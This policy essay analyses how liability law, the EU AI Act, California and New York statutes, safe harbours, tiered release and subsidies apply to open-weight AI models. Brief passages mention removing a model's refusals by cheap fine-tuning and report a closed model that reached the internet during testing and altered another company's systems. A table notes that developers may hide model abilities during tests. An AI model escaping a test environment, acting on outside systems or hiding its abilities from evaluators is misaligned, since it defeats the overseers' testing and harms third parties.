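Developers can also blame whoever changed the model. If someone fine-tuned away its refusals and a criminal then used it, both made deliberate choices after the release. Courts sometimes treat such choices as breaking the causal link between the release and the harm, but less readily when the developer could have foreseen them. Any developer that publishes weights today can foresee that someone will remove the refusals, so the outcome of such a case is hard to predict.

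These obstacles reduce s, the share of the harm that a developer expects to pay for. In the earlier example, the harmful release became unprofitable for the developer once s rose above a fifth. If victims can prove their case for only 2% of the harm, courts would have to award more than ten times the damage in each successful case to make that release unprofitable, and few courts would award that much.

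### Europe's new product liability rules

EU countries have to apply *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a new law on defective products, from 9 December 2026. Under it, an injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Software, including AI systems, counts as a product whether people install it or use it over the internet. Courts may presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

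The directive covers only products that reach the market after that date, so claims about the version of Kimi K3 that Moonshot published in July fall under the old 1985 rules. The directive also depends on national laws. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reports that five days before the deadline the Austrian government had not yet put a bill before parliament.

Free and open-source software falls outside the directive if the supplier is not engaged in a commercial activity. Uploading it to a public repository does not by itself count as putting it on the market. The supply becomes commercial if the supplier charges a price or, in most cases, collects personal data in return. The directive also covers products that a business gives away in the course of its trade.

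The two Swiss universities that helped to build Apertus are therefore probably excluded. Meta is probably not excluded for Muse Spark Open, because it requires larger hosting companies to sign a separate agreement. Muse Glimmer is a harder case. Meta published it free under a standard open licence but, like most companies that publish weights, hopes to gain from it in other ways. A court may also have to decide whether a file containing only weights is software. The directive excludes mere information, such as the contents of an e-book, and does not mention weights.

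If a start-up builds a non-commercial model into a product that it sells, the start-up, not the model's developer, is liable for the model's defects. Gomes adds that companies deploying modified models bear product liability too. This gives start-ups a reason to test what they download, but many could not pay a large claim.

The directive is much better suited to accidents than to misuse. People can claim compensation for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost personal data. Financial loss and invasion of privacy do not trigger liability on their own. As ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains, a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will have to pay for injuries but not for money the agent loses.

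A patient injured during a ransom attack could therefore bring a claim, but the hospital could not recover the cost of its lost files. Someone depicted in a fake sexual image would need a medical diagnosis to bring one. Both claimants would also have to persuade a court that the product was defective. The directive requires courts to consider foreseeable misuse, but its examples are of misuse by inattentive workers and children, not by criminals.

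Liability may also reward developers for giving up control. Januschewsky notes that a manufacturer can be liable for faulty or missing security updates for as long as it controls the software. A developer that hosts its model clearly controls it, but one that has published the weights may escape this continuing liability.

A companion directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, would have made it easier to sue careless AI companies for other kinds of harm. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October 2026 debate in the European Parliament in which Socialists and Greens called for new AI liability rules and the centre-right answered that the AI Act was enough. The Commission had not proposed a replacement by then. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses with Brando Benifei,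 a member of the Parliament, the further difficulty of dividing responsibility among the companies along the chain.

### Safe harbours

Uncertainty about liability can also discourage harmless releases. A safe harbour would reduce that uncertainty by shielding developers from liability if they have taken specified precautions. The advocacy group Public Knowledge (2024) suggested one for open models that pass certification and testing, and De Gregorio would offer one to developers that follow good practice in evaluation, documentation and release.

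The objection is that a weak standard would excuse careless release. Suppose a developer has three options before publishing a model, and must pay for a quarter of any harm unless it meets the standard. The figures are invented and in millions of dollars.

| Precaution | Its cost | Expected harm afterwards | Developer's total cost without a safe harbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20 | 5 |
| A quick check | 0.5 | 18 | 5 |
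| Thorough tests and data filtering | 3 | 5 | 4.25 |

Without a safe harbour, the developer chooses the thorough precautions. If the law shields any developer that has done the quick check, the developer does only that, pays 0.5, and the expected harm rises from 5 to 18. If the law shields only developers that have taken the thorough precautions, the developer still takes them and saves 1.25.

A safe harbour is also worth no more to a developer than the liability it removes. If victims could recover only 2% of the harm, a developer that took no precautions would expect to pay 0.4, which is less than even the quick check costs, so no developer would take precautions just to qualify for the safe harbour. Governments that want safe harbours to improve safety therefore have to make liability effective first.

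*An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, an October 2026 Manhattan Institute proposal by Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer, avoids this problem by offering developers a safe harbour from antitrust law instead. Antitrust law limits cooperation between competitors, but the safe harbour would let leading laboratories work together on safety and on preventing theft and distillation of their models. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

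The laboratories want this protection. Just Security reports that company lawyers are reluctant to let researchers contact their peers at other companies about security because the law is unclear. The trade could give start-ups a steady supply of American models and make Chinese ones less appealing.

The bargain's safety depends on the evaluation. An evaluator under pressure to keep to the schedule might pass a dangerous model, and the laboratory could then cite the result if anyone complained. But a laboratory that wanted the antitrust protection without competition from its own free model would have reason to hope the model failed. The bargain would need a fallback, such as publishing a smaller version when the main one is too dangerous.

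### How the EU's AI Act treats open models

The AI Act mostly imposes duties that apply before anyone suffers harm. Providers of general-purpose models have to prepare technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and summarise their training data. Providers of open models have to do only the copyright policy and the training data summary. To qualify for this exemption, according to Interoperable Europe's *Overview of EU legislation on free and open source software* (2024), they must let people use, change and distribute the model, and must publish its weights and information about its architecture and use.

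De Gregorio finds the phrase "free and open-source" ambiguous. If regulators required developers to release training data as well as weights, Llama, Mistral's models and DeepSeek's would lose the exemption, but if they required only weights, some dangerous models might escape scrutiny. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines partly resolve this by excluding models whose licences require some users to buy separate commercial terms. Muse Spark Open would probably fail that test, while GLM 5.2, which has an MIT licence, would pass. The exemption thus rewards developers for giving up income from hosting companies rather than for taking precautions. It also leaves start-ups with less information about the models they build on.

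Open models lose the relief if they pose what the Act calls systemic risk. As Gomes explains, the Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, though the developer can dispute it. The Commission can also designate models trained with fewer calculations. The developer of a model classed as posing systemic risk has to evaluate it, reduce serious risks and protect it against theft.

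A limit on training computation favors developers that get more ability from less computation. The hypothetical model used earlier to illustrate China's draft export rules uses 50 billion parameters at a time and took 9 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, just below the European limit. Distillation can also keep a capable model under the limit.

Adapters face a limit too. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than about a third as much computation as the original training. For the invented model, that would be 3 × 10²⁴ calculations. Fine-tuning it on 100,000 tokens, more than enough for the few examples that can remove refusals, takes about

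6 × (50 × 10⁹) × 10⁵ = 3 × 10¹⁶.

That is a hundred-millionth of the limit. Gomes calls this a blind spot, because the changes that matter most for safety fall far below the limit. The limit still protects honest start-ups, few of which could evaluate a whole model each time they adapted it.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). On 24 August the Commission sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models. Mätzler, whose firm represents such providers in the EU, says the Commission now expects providers to have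 their documentation ready (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

De Gregorio notes that the Act applies to a foreign developer as soon as its model is available in the EU, for instance on Hugging Face. But it would be hard to collect a fine from a Chinese company with no European office. For open weights, the Commission's most useful power is to demand information and tests before release, since an order to withdraw a model would come too late.

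The Act is stricter about tools made for abuse. 第一财经 reported in August that a ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material would take effect on 2 December. The exemption for open-source systems does not cover banned practices, so someone who shares such a tool for free also breaks the law, though regulators would still have to find that person.

### State laws in the United States

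California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, has no exemption for open weights. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the European threshold, as Chae and colleagues note. Developers of these models must publish a report with each new release and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. SB 53 does not require developers to pass a test, nor does it stop them from publishing a dangerous model.

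New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, also focuses on large developers, whether their models are open or closed, but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident.

The high training and revenue thresholds protect start-ups and universities, but they also exempt many strong open models. To reach 10²⁶ calculations, the hypothetical model would need about 330 trillion tokens of training text, eleven times what it used. A company has little reason to stay small just to avoid writing a framework. Meta could not avoid the requirements by publishing through a subsidiary, because California counts the revenue of affiliated companies. But a small developer with a very dangerous model would have few duties.

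The penalties are also modest. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation. By August, Anthropic was earning $1 million about every eight minutes. These laws work mainly by giving the public, investors and courts a written promise to judge a company by.

An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have gone much further by making developers of the largest models take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, including harm from versions that others had fine-tuned for less than $10 million. Anyone who spent $10 million or more on fine-tuning would have taken over the responsibility. Under the European rules, by contrast, nobody has a provider's duties for a small modification that removes a model's refusals.

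De Gregorio argues that a duty like SB 1047's favours closed models, because a developer that has published its weights cannot see or control what people do with them. The developer does lose control after release, but it decides whether to publish, and could reasonably be held responsible for a risk it knew it could not manage later. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, say that most such proposals failed over concerns about harm to innovation.

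The voluntary federal review introduced in June 2026 may have the opposite bias. The trade publication Forkast reports that it applies only to closed models. If so, a company could avoid up to 30 days of review by publishing a model's weights. MacCarthy argues in Tech Policy Press that the method of release should make no difference. During a test, Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet because of a testing company's mistake and altered another company's systems. Publishing the weights of a later version would not make that behaviour less likely.

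### Tests and tiered release

In "Beyond the Binary", Özcan and colleagues propose that developers open a model only as far as evidence of its safety allows. Anyone could still download most models. If a model crossed a safety threshold but was valuable for science, only approved researchers could download it, much as researchers must now apply to use medical records from UK Biobank. Others could use the model in a protected environment (a sandbox) without obtaining its weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any of these arrangements.

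The middle tier is fragile. If 200 laboratories held the weights and each had a 1% chance of leaking them in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰,

or about 87%. A sandbox avoids this because the weights stay in one place, but then a university depends on the operator's permission.

Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to set the thresholds and testing methods, with help from specialists in fields such as biology and chemistry. Security agencies could contribute secret information about threats. Developers would have to pay for vetting researchers and running the sandboxes. This puts the cost on the companies that create the risk, but like other fixed costs, it is hardest for small developers to bear. A company that earns nothing directly from releasing a free model may keep it closed instead.

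In June 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a framework that would require developers of frontier models to submit them to the US government's CAISI before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute concludes that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up. It regards liability for severe harm, with no blanket safe harbour, as the backstop.

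A late test result would still be useful for a closed model, but for open weights, legislators have to decide what happens when the testers run out of time. In the earlier example, where one model in five was dangerous, publishing an untested model was worth 40 on average and publishing after a perfect test was worth 64. Suppose the testers can examine only half of all models.

- If developers may publish the other half untested, the average is (64 + 40)/2 = 52.
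- If the other half stay unpublished, the average is 64/2 = 32.

In this example, letting the untested models through is better. But if a dangerous model did 400 units of harm instead of 120, publishing a model untested would be worth −16 on average. Letting half the models through untested would then give 24, compared with 32 for holding them back. Legislators could therefore allow release after a missed deadline for ordinary models but not for those near the frontier in biology or hacking. In 2024, NTIA similarly advised the government to set criteria for which models needed testing before their weights became widely available.

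The institute also asks who should run the tests. Private companies could compete for the work, but they would have to build an industry from nothing. Government testers might be faster and more independent, given that the United States has only about five frontier laboratories.

If developers choose and pay private testers, the testers have a reason to please them. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013, economists assigned pollution auditors to factories at random and paid them from a common fund. This made auditors far less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories cut their pollution. A government could assign testers to AI developers in the same way and fund them with a fee based on each developer's revenue, so small developers would pay little but still be tested.

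### Why weak rules for adapters can make products less safe

Legislators who want to avoid regulating open developers may prefer to regulate the companies that adapt models for particular uses. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* how this can reduce safety. In the simplest version of their model, a developer brings a product to some level of safety, an adapter raises it further, and the two share the revenue. Customers pay more for a safer product. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds.

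Let g be the level the developer reaches and f the final level. If the two companies split the revenue equally,

developer's profit = f/2 − g²

adapter's profit = f/2 − (f − g)².

Without any rules, each company adds 0.25 to the product's safety level, because adding more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The final level is 0.5. Now suppose a law requires the adapter to bring the level to at least 0.4. The developer knows the adapter will do this even without help, because a product at 0.4 still earns the adapter a small profit, while abandoning it earns nothing. The developer therefore adds no safety, and the adapter does only the minimum. The product ends up at 0.4, less safe than it was without the law.

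The table gives the results for this and other rules.

| Rule | Level the developer reaches | Final level | Developer's profit | Adapter's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Adapter must reach 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Adapter must reach 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and adapter 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A stricter rule for the adapter alone improves safety, but it eliminates the adapter's profit and increases the developer's. Rules for both companies double the level of safety and leave both better off. Each company gains from the other's extra work and can rely on that work because the law requires it. A promise between the companies would not achieve the same result, because the adapter would do better by cutting back once the developer had finished.

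Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule for adapters will lower safety under any revenue split that gives both companies a share. The effect also appeared in a simulation with one developer, three adapters and a choice between safety and performance, where a rule for the adapters alone made two of the three products less safe.

The economic model fits some open releases better than others. Meta, Moonshot and Alibaba seek payment from companies that host their AI models, so they share revenue roughly as in the economic model. The argument barely applies to a developer that earns nothing from adapters. The economic model also has customers paying for safety, which is plausible when a medical chatbot gives fewer wrong answers but not when a safeguard protects strangers. Adapters in it can only add safety, whereas real ones can also remove safeguards the developer built in. The result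 is a good reason not to regulate only start-ups, but it does not show how much a particular law would reduce safety.

### Paying for safer open models

Liability and tests can stop a harmful release, but a developer that would lose money on a useful release needs a reward, such as the grant in the earlier example of too little release. De Gregorio suggests grants and tax credits for developers that evaluate and document their models well. Özcan and colleagues ask public and charitable funders to support research on safeguards that keep working after release.

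Governments could attach conditions to this money. Filtering dangerous biology out of the training data needs little computing, so a subsidy for it could be small. The government should pay only after independent testers have attacked the model, because otherwise developers will have a reason to choose a filter that seems effective but doesn't work. A subsidy can also encourage filtering by developers whose releases would be exempt under every threshold, though it can't stop a developer who turns it down from releasing an unfiltered model.

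Upadhyay and colleagues propose requiring each large laboratory to publish a small "analog" of its largest closed model, trained in a similar way and distilled from it. Outside researchers could then study safety methods on the analog and see whether the results might apply to the large model. A small model would do less damage if someone misused it, but it would also be less useful to a company that needs an alternative to Claude. The laboratories would have reason to object, because competitors could also learn from the analog.

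None of these designs covers every developer, because a rival abroad can keep publishing. The table compares what each would mean for the actors it covers and for anonymous users, whom most of the designs don't cover.

| Design | Large developer | Start-up that fine-tunes or deploys | Hosting site or inference provider | Anonymous user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product liability without fault | Pays for injuries from commercial releases; may escape if victims cannot trace the model | Pays for defects in free models it builds in; may go bankrupt instead | Pays if it sells a defective product itself | Pays nothing unless found |
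| Safe harbour for specified precautions | Gains certainty and pays for precautions; may do only the minimum | Gains if it can afford the precautions | Gains if the law covers it too | No change |
| EU relief for open models | Saves paperwork; may train just below 10²⁵ calculations | Avoids most duties for small changes, but gets less information | Gains more models to offer | Can remove refusals without reaching the limit for modifiers |
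| California's and New York's reporting laws | Pays for reports and a safety framework; may stay below the training limit | Usually exempt | Gains information about models | No change |
| Mandatory tests and tiered release | Pays through fees and delay, and gains credible proof of safety; may hide abilities during tests | Gains test results, but loses downloads of the riskiest models | Pays to check what it may offer | Loses easy access; may use a leaked or foreign copy |
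| Duties on hosts and inference providers | Pays little | Pays through delays and false alarms | Pays for monitoring; may move abroad | Loses unmonitored hosting; may run a model at home |
| Safety rules for adapters only | Gains by leaving the work to adapters | Pays for most of the safety | Pays only if it adapts models itself | Ignores the rules |
| Public funding for safer models | Gains grants, but gives up some abilities; may choose superficial safeguards | Gains safer models to build on | Gains safer models to offer | May choose a different model |
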